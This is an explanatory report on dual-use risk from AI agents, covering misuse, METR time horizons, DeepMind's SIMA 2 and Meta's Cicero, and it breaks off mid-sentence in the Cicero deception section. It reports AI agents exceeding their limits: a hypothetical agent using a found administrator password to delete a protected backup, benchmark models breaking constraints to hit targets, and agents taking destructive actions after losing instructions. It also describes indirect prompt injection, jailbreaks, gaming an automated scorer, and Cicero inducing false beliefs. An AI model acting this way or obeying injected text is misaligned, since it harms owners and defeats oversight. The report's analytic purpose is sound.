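# Dual-use risk from more capable AI agents that act in games, simulations and the real world

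## Why one capability serves both good and harmful ends

An AI agent is a computer system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and takes an action, often for hundreds of steps. Most agents today consist of a large language model (the kind behind a chatbot) and software that lets the model run programs, open web pages or operate equipment. People have built agents that play video games, negotiate, fly drones, run small shops, break into computer networks and carry out laboratory experiments.

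A capability is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The term is older than AI, and export-control law uses it for goods with both civilian and military applications. The problem is unusually general with AI agents because much of their improvement comes from getting better at planning, recovering from mistakes or using tools, and these skills help with almost any task, including harmful ones.

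*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency when it acts more directly in the world, has longer-range goals and needs less instruction or supervision from people. A language model that can plan and book a whole holiday has a good deal of agency, far more than an image classifier.

### An agent that tidies files

An agent's owner might ask it to sort four thousand files in a downloads folder. The agent lists the folder, opens files to work out what they are, creates new folders, moves the files into them and checks that none are missing.

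The agent's environment is whatever it acts on, here the computer's disk. Its action space is the set of actions it can take, here reading, renaming, moving and deleting files. Tools and permissions determine the action space, so if the owner withdraws permission to delete, the action space shrinks even though the language model inside the agent stays the same. The owner might first run the agent in a sandbox, an environment intended to prevent the agent's actions from having effects outside it, such as a copy of the disk on a machine with no network connection.

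Suppose a thief gains access to the owner's computer and tells the same agent to find tax returns and saved passwords and send them to an outside address. The agent lists the folder, opens files to identify them, picks out the ones that match, copies them and checks that the copies are complete. It takes nearly all the same steps when it tidies the owner's files. The only new step is sending, which any agent that shares documents for its owner can already do. If a developer improves the agent's ability to recognise a tax return inside a badly named PDF, the owner and the thief benefit about equally.

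The owner could change the agent's action space by cutting off its network access. The developer could add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse requests that look like theft or screening requests with a filter. Neither cutting off access nor adding safeguards removes the agent's skill.

A capability gain is a measured rise in what an agent can complete, or in how reliably or cheaply it does so. It can happen without a new model. Chan and colleagues use the word scaffolding for the prompts, memory, planning routines and tool connections that developers add to a model, and better scaffolding can make the same model a more capable agent. They doubt that tests before release are enough, partly because users can later retrain the model, connect it to new tools or restructure how they call it.

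### Misuse, misaligned action and error

The file agent can do damage by several routes, and they call for different remedies.

Misuse is harm that an agent does because a person directs it to. That person can be the user, such as a thief, or an outsider who hides instructions in a document. For example, an agent may open a file to sort it, read a line telling it to email the folder somewhere, and do so. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

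Misaligned action occurs when an agent's own choices cause harm that neither the user nor the developer wanted. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up 50 gigabytes of disk space, and the largest item on the disk is a write-protected backup. The agent finds an administrator password in a text file, uses it to remove the protection, and deletes the backup, which frees the space as requested.

Plain error is simpler. The plan was to move a folder, another folder had the same name, and the agent overwrote it.

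*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 sets of tests for agent safety and found evidence of each route to harm. On AgentHarm, a misuse benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 48–55% of harmful tasks when it had tools, and 73% when testers added a jailbreak, a standard piece of text that gets round refusals. On ODCV-Bench, which tests for misaligned action, frontier models broke constraints to hit a target, in some cases even though they recognised the violation. On ToolEmu, which looks for mistakes in the use of tools, even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. Several of these tests used models that are now old, so the results show that each route exists but are a poor guide to current rates.

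The risks of misuse, prompt injection and misaligned action seem fairly separate. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four benchmarks covering these risks and checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10, indistinguishable from chance. The comparison used only four benchmarks, and failing to find agreement is weaker evidence than finding disagreement. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a model that refuses to help with misuse will also avoid misaligned actions.

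Some incidents are hard to classify because a software fault can look like disobedience. When an agent's working memory fills up, its software usually compresses the history into a summary, which can omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents lost instructions this way and then took destructive actions that their users had explicitly ruled out.

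A more capable agent causes less harm through error but can do more harm through misuse. It makes fewer mistakes per step, so it overwrites fewer folders, but it also finishes the thief's job more often. The potential for misuse also grows because, as Chan and colleagues stress, the result depends much less on the expertise of the person giving the orders once an agent can run a whole job without help. A thief no longer needs to be able to tell a password database from a log file.

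It isn't clear whether greater capability makes misaligned action more or less likely. A more capable agent misreads fewer instructions, which helps, but it also finds more ways around obstacles, such as using a password it finds in a text file.

Better agents can still make more mistakes in total, because people give them bigger jobs. If mistakes per action fall tenfold while the number of actions rises twentyfold, the total number of mistakes doubles. Chan and colleagues worry about this kind of reliance, particularly when the user doesn't know enough to see that something has gone wrong.

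### Marginal risk

How much an agent helps a thief depends on what the thief could already do. Someone with a little experience and access to an unlocked computer can copy every PDF on it with a one-line command, so the agent adds almost nothing to what that person can do on that machine.

Marginal risk is the harm an AI system makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. If the severity stays fixed, marginal risk is then

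(probability with the agent − probability without it) × severity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent scores 95% on a test of finding sensitive files. Using the agent might raise an experienced thief's chance of success from 98% to 99%, and a novice's from 10% to 80%. The marginal risk is seventy times greater with the novice, even though the agent's test score is the same. The test measures only the agent's ability, but marginal risk also depends on who uses the agent and what other obstacles they face.

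*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this risk with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything the actor has for reaching it, including expertise, money, materials, access and staff. AI supplies some rungs, and whether the actor reaches the gate depends on how many are still missing. For example, an actor who uses AI to learn how uranium enrichment works still needs centrifuges.

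In a study cited by CSIS, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. If one person in ten succeeded without the model, that would mean about one in three succeeded with it. A separate trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed multistage work in a physical laboratory. The protocol result alone would have suggested a larger effect. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and a sample of that size could miss a moderate effect, so it offers limited reassurance about the models of late 2026.

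Estimates of marginal risk also depend on what a new model is compared with. CSIS compares it with the tools an actor already has. If those tools include last year's model, each release may add only a little risk, and many small additions can accumulate without anyone judging any one of them significant. Comparing with a world without AI avoids this problem, but it attributes to the newest model everything its predecessors made possible. There doesn't seem to be a neutral baseline, so an estimate means little without a stated one.

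A risk assessment should also count defensive uses. An agent that can find exposed passwords for a thief can also find them for their owner, who can then change them. CSIS lists defensive use among the things an evaluation should report, along with the actor, the bottleneck that the model removes and the physical constraints that remain.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small improvements in reliability can have large effects on what an agent completes. If a task has *n* independent steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the whole task, then the chance of finishing is *pⁿ*. For example, one simulated attack on a company network that testers use has 32 steps, so under these assumptions the chance of completing it is *p*³².

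| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Task length with even odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 72% | about 69 steps |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% multiplies the completion rate for a 32-step task by 21, though the gain looks modest in tests of single steps. As the last column shows, halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the length of task the agent can handle.

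If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, an agent completes all *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*, whatever the task is for. For the same *p*, an agent that needs 32 steps to reorganise an archive is as likely to succeed as one that needs 32 steps to steal from it.

However, the formula is wrong in some important ways, partly because agents can retry failed steps. Suppose the 90% agent can detect every failed step and retry it once. Its effective reliability per step becomes 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%, and its chance of completing the task rises from 3% to 72% with no improvement in the underlying skill. Recovery from mistakes therefore matters a lot in agents, and a test that allows no second attempts can badly underestimate what they can do.

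Someone can also restart the whole task. At a 3% success rate per run, twenty independent runs give about a 46% chance of at least one success. Here good and harmful uses do differ, because an agent can be too unreliable for honest work and still be useful to a criminal. An owner who wants a disk tidied can't accept nineteen wrecked disks for one success, but a thief trying twenty different computers may accept that record, provided the failures don't alert anybody.

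Repeated attempts at a task are also not independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, gives an example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent has a 50% chance on each try at the mixed tasks, its average success rate across all the tasks is 50%. Ten tries at every task would then raise the share it solves to only about 67%, because repetition doesn't help with the tasks it always fails. If it instead had an independent 50% chance on each try at every task, ten tries would raise that share to 99.9%.

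### How fast agents are improving

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress in agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. This measure resembles the last column of the table, but uses human working time instead of steps.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the method as METR applied it to a suite of 228 software tasks. METR pays software engineers to attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program scores the results. For each agent METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time *t* rises:

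log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

At even odds the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR (2026) had earlier estimated a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025, so growth has sped up.

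A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours, not to how long the agent works alone; METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. That person is a newcomer with little background on the project, who will be slower than a colleague who knows the code. The agent also succeeds on such tasks only about half the time, which most people would not accept from anything with permission to delete their files. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The *pⁿ* formula gives a crude estimate of about one-seventieth of the 50% figure, or under 25 minutes for an agent with a 27-hour horizon. This suggests that the 50% horizon is a better guide to what an attacker who can retry without penalty can achieve than to what an owner can safely delegate.

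The growth rate of time horizons looks more reliable than any single estimate. As of January 2026, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that was much too low. November's 27 hours is close to the original guess, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the newer one comes from a harder set of tasks.

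In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, but this possible bias remains untested.

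Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, which is that equal multiples of human time aren't equal gains in difficulty. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the chart shows both as tenfold jumps. They don't dispute the exponential growth.

The larger doubt is what kind of work the tasks represent. METR drew them mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and made them self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. Its November update added tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful,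 and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents' performance on real work also seems to lag behind their benchmark results. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That is close to a 50% horizon of a few hours, far below 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculated that at 80% success, benchmark-based horizons were 33 times what OpenAI saw internally and 41 times what Google saw. The benchmark horizons in that comparison are extrapolated from a different index, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. It is believable that horizons are shorter on real work, though, since METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks. OpenAI's 46% was double the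 March figure of 23%, so performance on real work is improving quickly from a lower base.

This unevenness affects harmful uses as much as good ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train on it automatically. Much of computer intrusion is also easy to check, because a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't. CSIS gives this as one reason why cyber risks have arrived sooner than others. In the file agent's case, it is easier to check whether the tax returns reached the outside address than whether the folders are arranged in a way the owner likes, which is a matter of taste. In some areas, the harmful version of a skill could improve faster than the useful one simply because it is easier to score.

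### From the test to the world

One question about a claimed gain in what agents can do is what good and harm it made possible, for whom, and compared with what they could do before.

A test result may not hold outside the test environment. When a skill that an agent learned or showed in a simulation carries over to the real world, engineers call this sim-to-real transfer. An agent may do worse on a real disk, with its broken links and half-finished downloads, than on the clean copy in the sandbox. It may also do better, because a real user supplies more time, tools and attempts than the testers did. Good behaviour may not carry over either. Li and colleagues found that how safe agents appear changes systematically with how realistic the test environment is. Whoever decides whether an agent may only read real systems, act on them with approval or act unattended therefore has to judge how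 far to trust the test result.

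## SIMA 2: a general agent trained in video games

Video games are a safe place to test how far an agent's skills carry over to new surroundings, because mistakes in a game damage nothing outside it. In November 2025, Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, an agent that follows a user's instructions in many different three-dimensional games. If a user types "find a campfire", the agent walks around looking for one, using the same screen, keyboard and mouse controls as a person.

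DeepMind's earlier game agents tried to get a high score or win. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes their progress from a network that learned 49 Atari games to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and then AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. The real world has no score, so the company turned to agents that do what a user asks. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the first, SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent). SIMA 1 learned about 600 short skills, such as turning left or climbing a ladder, but it couldn't hold a conversation or work out an indirect request.

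### From the screen to the keyboard

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini, Google's family of large language models, further trained on video-game play. The SIMA Team (2025) started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a less capable but faster member of the family, because the agent has to act in real time.

The agent works in a loop. The software around the model adds the newest screen image to the model's input, which also contains recent images, the user's instructions and the model's earlier text. The model then writes a short text in a fixed format, and an ordinary program turns it into key presses, mouse clicks and small mouse movements. The game responds, and the loop starts again with a new image. The agent can use 96 keys and the mouse. It gets no hidden information from the game, such as its exact coordinates.

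The model can also write reasoning and speech. When a user says "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato", the model first writes a private note identifying the red house down the street. It then replies and produces the key presses that take the character there.

Most of the training data came from people. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving live instructions and the other playing, so that each instruction caused the actions that followed it. Players don't normally write down their reasoning, so the team used the larger Gemini Pro to add reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good recordings. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the agent tried tasks that a program could check and earned a reward for success. All of this took place in seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator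 3, and three research simulations.

Nearly all of SIMA 2's ability to complete these tasks came from its training on gameplay. Without that training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in those ten environments and Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even after the team had put considerable effort into the prompts. Models of that period had broad knowledge of games but still played them poorly. A language model's general knowledge was therefore a poor guide to what it could do as an agent in a new kind of environment, and a developer with the right recordings could quickly improve its performance.

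SIMA 2 lost some of its other abilities during training. Compared with the Gemini model it started from, it scored 8% lower on coding, 15% lower on competition mathematics and almost 20% lower on hard science questions. The team calls the loss minor, but the drop in science seems too large for that description. The loss was still much less severe than in some earlier projects, where training on actions destroyed a model's ability to converse.

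### Scores against SIMA 1 and against people

SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in the games it had trained on, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). The SIMA Team says, less exactly, that the success rate effectively doubled. The tasks started from saved game positions that weren't in the training data. A program checked some tasks by looking for text on the screen, such as a message that the player had picked up wood. For others, five people watched each video and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

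The human players whom SIMA 2 nearly tied knew the games well, but they worked under the agent's time limits, which were as short as three seconds on some tasks. They lost time to inattention, lag and fiddly controls, and they did better when the team removed the limits. SIMA 2's performance is therefore close to that of an experienced player who is rushed. Combat was one of its weaker areas. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly, and a deer that escapes is difficult to chase.

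SIMA 2 did much worse in the two games that the team had kept out of its training, ASKA (about building a Viking village) and Minecraft. The Minecraft test used 50 types of task from the MineDojo benchmark. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each game. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks of 26 types, while SIMA 1 did so for only two types, collecting dirt and fighting spiders.

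The team also recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they completed about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks, though a person stops being a beginner after two or three tasks. The team describes SIMA 2 as approaching those rates, so it failed most of the time. People tended to run out of time, while the agent's failures came from poor exploration.

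ASKA is probably a cleaner test than Minecraft because it only became available in June 2024. The internet is full of writing and video about Minecraft, so Gemini had learned a lot about that game before anyone trained it to play games.

These results are a poor guide to how agents handle unfamiliar games at the end of 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of reasoning, measures this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games without instructions, where players must work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude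 Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup.

That is a very large change in eight months. Astra's two scores also differ by 30 points, even though the model was the same and only the test setup changed. However, the ARC games don't require quick reactions in a three-dimensional world, so a model that does well on them could still be unable to catch a deer.

### Practice without human players

Recordings of people are slow and expensive to collect, so the SIMA Team built a way for the agent to practise without them. One Gemini model looks at the game and sets a task that seems achievable, such as putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with marks for completing the task and avoiding pointless actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team then trains the agent on its own scored attempts and repeats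 the process. The model that sets tasks can also use the scores to give the agent more practice where it is weak, as it did with ASKA's unusual crafting menu.

The team first tried this on a fixed list of tasks in ASKA. At the start, SIMA 2 succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for hours.

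It isn't clear how much of this to believe, because the Gemini scorer that supplied the training signal also supplied the reported results. An agent trained against a scorer can learn to get higher scores without getting better at the task. The team had adjusted the scoring rules to agree with human preferences, but only on a small set of videos. A separate test is more convincing. A person guided the agent through the opening of ASKA, one instruction at a time, and the version that had practised alone got much further than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an hour. The scorer's quirks can't explain the shelter, though the test covered only one game and one sequence of goals.

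The supply of games is also limited, so the team turned to Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates an interactive world from a text description or an image. Genie 3 is a world model, which means it predicts what should appear on the screen after each action rather than following rules a programmer wrote for that world. According to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, Genie 3 isn't given the agent's goal and only simulates the consequences of the agent's actions.

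SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research simulations, but it could find its way to named objects in photorealistic streets and landscapes generated by Genie. The team then let it practise in urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose by 25 points or more on many of these tasks. It also improved on most of the tasks in natural scenes, where it had never practised. Gemini again did the scoring, and most of the tasks involved navigation.

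Flaws in a generated world may also limit what an agent can learn there. Genie 3 could keep a simulation going for only a few minutes and keep about one minute of it in memory. Jackson, in *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, adds that it couldn't reproduce real places accurately, or show legible text unless the prompt specified the text. An agent could hardly learn to read a warning label in such a world, though it could learn simpler tasks such as walking to a red mushroom.

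The practice loop probably matters more for dual-use risk than any of the scores. It needs an environment, a starting agent and a model that can judge success from a video, and nothing in it is specific to games. Someone could in principle use it to train an agent on other software, including software they mean to abuse. The main obstacle is that the agent fails many times as it practises. Unlike failures in ASKA, thousands of failed attempts on a bank's website would attract attention, so a misuser would need a good private copy of the target.

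### Does skill in games carry over?

Transfer is easiest to find between similar games, but even there it can be uneven. *GameWAM*, an agent that learned from Minecraft, played VoxeLibre, a free game in much the same style, without further training. *GameWAM* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of six simple tasks. The agent chopped down a tree in 85% of attempts and placed a block in 80%, but killed a cow in only 10%. The test left out menus because the two games' menus differ too much.

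*Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models' performance in games is related to their performance on real-world tasks. The researchers tested 25 models that handle both images and text on 1,000 questions about toy games and 400 about real images and videos. The game questions included counting stacked blocks and predicting which face of a cube ends up on top after it rolls. Some of the real-world questions used videos of people assembling IKEA furniture. The researchers matched the game and real-world questions by the kind of reasoning they require, such as spatial reasoning or planning a sequence of steps.

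Models that did well on the games also did well on the real images. The correlation between the two scores was 0.935, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlation between the models' rankings was also 0.935.

The correlation doesn't show that training on games produces real-world skill. The 25 models ranged from small ones with two billion parameters to the best commercial systems, and a stronger model tends to do better at almost everything because it is larger or had better training. Scores in translation and coding would probably correlate across these models too, but that wouldn't show that practising translation teaches a model to code. The study compared finished models, so it couldn't separate the effect of games from everything else that went into them. Liu and colleagues also note that the correlation doesn't establish that models solve both kinds of problem in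 the same way.

The correlation is also less useful for comparing the best models than it sounds. Combining the published scores for each type of reasoning gives these approximate totals for six of the models:

| Model | Toy games | Real images and videos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74% | 59% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 59% | 61% |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 14% | 32% |
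| InternVL3.5-2B | 9% | 21% |

GPT-5.6-Sol beat Qwen3.8-27B by 24 points on games but by only about one point on real images. Much of the correlation comes from the large gap between weak and strong models, so the game scores would have been little help in choosing among the top four.

Liu and colleagues also tried something closer to a test of transfer, showing four models one solved game problem before each real-world question. On average, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on questions about satisfying several constraints at once, with one model going from 24% to 40%. It fell by 4.9 points on questions about fine visual detail, where all four models did worse, and by 1.3 points overall. The help was weak, because the researchers picked the example at random and included only the final answer, without the working. The result therefore doesn't show what thousands of hours of game training would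 do.

To find that out, researchers have to train one of two copies of a model on games, then compare both on something else. *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on robot tasks. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play across 31 games in a month. The researchers then trained a separate model to infer which keys a player had pressed from the images before and after each moment. They used it to add key presses to more than 1,000 hours of YouTube gameplay, which doesn't show them. They trained a small model on this material, taught it robot tasks, and compared it with a copy that had learned the same tasks without the game training.

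| Success rate on robot tasks | No game training | People's recordings | Recordings plus YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated arm) | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Meta-World (simulated arm) | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| CANVAS (simulated navigation) | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Real arm, moving a cube into a box | 70% | 80% | 80% |

This is evidence of a causal effect. The gain was largest on LIBERO's long tasks, where success rose from 54% to 94%. Choi and colleagues suggest that games teach a model to connect what it sees with what it should do next over many steps.

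The data don't fully support the headline claim that game skills transfer to real physical tasks. Most of the gains were on simulated robots. The real arm made 30 attempts with each model, so the difference between 70% and 80% is three extra successes, which could easily be luck. The two best results, 96.6% and 83.3%, came from different versions of the model, and the YouTube material that helped with navigation made the simulated arm worse. Games gave the models a head start, but they still needed robot training, including 208 demonstrations for the real arm. The experiments didn't compare games with an equal amount of practice at another on-screen activity, so it isn't certain that games in particular were responsible for the gains.

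Researchers have also found some transfer to reasoning. Liu and colleagues cite Game-RL, in which training on problems built from games improved models' reasoning about images. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark, where reinforcement learning on single games sometimes improved performance outside them. Training on games seems likely to help with other tasks that share their structure, but it seems quite unlikely that anyone can judge from a game score alone how well an agent will do elsewhere.

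### Robots, desktops and cheating

DeepMind sees robotics as the main goal. According to SiliconANGLE, Frederic Besse, an engineer on the project, told reporters that a robot needs both a high-level understanding of what to do and low-level control of its joints and wheels. SIMA 2 mainly addresses high-level understanding. Its skills at finding objects, using tools and following instructions could help a robot in a warehouse, but learning to act through a keyboard does not teach it physical control, such as how hard to grip a glass.

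The real world is "both harder and easier than video games", according to Julian Togelius, a game-AI researcher quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. It may be harder because real objects break, and easier because gravity works the same way in every building, while each new game has its own rules. Drones offer much better evidence than SIMA 2 on whether skills learned in simulation transfer to physical machines.

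The agent has more immediate uses inside games. Moufarek and Bolton suggest companions that understand what is happening around the player, and automatic testers that keep working when developers change the game. Since the agent needs only a screen and controls, a studio wouldn't have to rewrite its game to use it.

Cheaters could benefit for the same reason, by having an agent of this kind gather resources around the clock in an online game and then selling them for real money. Anti-cheat software that looks only for tampering with the game's code would not detect the agent, because it plays by pressing keys, as a human does. Farming resources this way is the most plausible misuse of SIMA 2, since it is nearly identical to what the agent was trained to do. The harm would be modest in most games, but it could affect thousands of people in a game with a player-run economy.

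The same controls operate almost every program on an ordinary computer. An agent that can read an unfamiliar game menu and click the right button has part of what it needs to fill in web forms, open fake accounts or move through somebody's email. This kind of misuse is plausible for agents in general, but SIMA 2 probably adds little to the risk. The SIMA Team tested the agent in virtual worlds, not on office software, and found that it struggled with long tasks and had a short memory. Fraudsters at the end of 2026 can also already get agents designed for computer work.

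Military use is more speculative. SIMA 2's tasks included hunting deer and fighting skeletons, but pressing a key to swing an axe in Valheim involves none of the sensing, aiming or flight control that a real weapon requires, and combat was one of the agent's weaker skills. A more realistic worry is that someone could use the same general method, which combines recorded play with automatic practice, to train a different agent in a military simulator.

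### Why DeepMind limited access

DeepMind released SIMA 2 as a limited research preview to a small group of academics and game developers. In the announcement, Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the company said it did this to gather feedback from several disciplines and better understand the risks and how to reduce them. It singled out the agent's ability to improve itself as calling for particular responsibility, but didn't name any specific harmful use.

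The focus on self-improvement makes sense. A developer can test a fixed agent before release and have some idea of what it can do. But if users can run the practice loop themselves, the agent may learn skills that nobody tested, in environments the developer never saw. Restricting access limits the loop to people DeepMind has chosen.

The general method is available outside DeepMind. Choi and colleagues published their recording tools, data and trained models, and the model that labelled the YouTube videos cost them about $800 to train. Their system is far less capable than SIMA 2 and can't hold a conversation, but it gives outsiders a starting point. DeepMind has also given wider access to its generated worlds than to its agent. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a successor to Genie 3 in October, and three weeks later *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced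 that Google AI Ultra subscribers could use it.

DeepMind's next project widens the agents' access in stages. The company is working with Fenris Creations, the studio behind the space game EVE Online. Thousands of players have shared the game's single universe, with its own trade networks and wars, for more than twenty years. Moufarek and Bolton describe a research programme that starts in an offline copy of the game with no live players, then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game, to study how people and agents get along in a shared world. DeepMind would consider bringing agents into EVE Online itself only once their capabilities are "mature", but Moufarek and Bolton don't specify what an agent would have to do, or refrain from doing, to count as mature.

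## Cicero and after: negotiation games and the skill of deceiving

SIMA 2 follows instructions, but it doesn't have to bargain with people or work out whether they are lying. Researchers have studied those skills mainly in games that players win by talking. The best-known case is Cicero, an agent Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy and announced in 2022.

In Diplomacy, a game first sold in 1959, seven players command the European powers just before the First World War. They use armies and fleets to compete for marked cities and provinces called supply centres, and a player who holds a majority of these wins. The game has no dice. Each turn, players first talk privately in pairs and can promise each other anything. They then all reveal their orders at once, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises.

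Two units of equal strength block each other, so an attack usually needs support from another unit, which can belong to a different player. A player who works with nobody makes little progress. But only one player can hold a majority, so a player who never turns on an ally is unlikely to win outright. Betrayal also works best against someone who trusts the betrayer, so even a ruthless player has a reason to be reliable most of the time.

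### How Cicero worked

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes Cicero, an agent with two main parts. One is a language model, small by today's standards, trained on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games. The other is a planner that chooses moves and gives the language model an "intent", a set of planned orders for Cicero and the player it is writing to. If the intent has Cicero entering Bulgaria with Italy's help, the model writes Italy a message asking for support there.

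To choose moves, the planner has to predict what everyone else will do. People don't play like perfect calculators, but simply imitating past games is also unreliable, so the planner combines the two. It assumes that player *i* picks the strategy πᵢ that maximises

*u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ *D*(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the player's expected result, given the other players' strategies π₋ᵢ. The strategy τᵢ is what a typical human would do after the same conversation, and *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far πᵢ departs from it. A larger λ makes the predicted player more typical and less calculating. For example, if England promises to withdraw, τᵢ shifts towards withdrawal. If England would gain a lot by attacking, the first term pulls the prediction back towards an attack, so Cicero can allow for lies without a separate lie detector.

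Cicero then picks its best response, turns it into an intent and drafts messages. Filters remove drafts that are nonsense, contradict the intent or would lower Cicero's expected score, such as a message warning a player of an attack. The planner recalculates each time Cicero sends or receives a message.

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents; an even split among seven players would be 14.3%. It finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Meta didn't tell the other players that they were playing with an AI, and none of their in-game messages suggested they had noticed.

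Cicero's success may come more from its planning than from its conversation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that Cicero wins most games but concluded that it hadn't mastered communication and persuasion.

### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Cicero's messages depend on the orders it currently plans to give, and the model that labelled the training messages with intents was trained on games in which players seemed to be telling the truth. On this account, a message is honest if it matches Cicero's plan when it is sent.

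Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, use a broader definition. They count as deception any systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or intentions of its own. They went through Cicero's transcripts and gave three kinds of counter-example:

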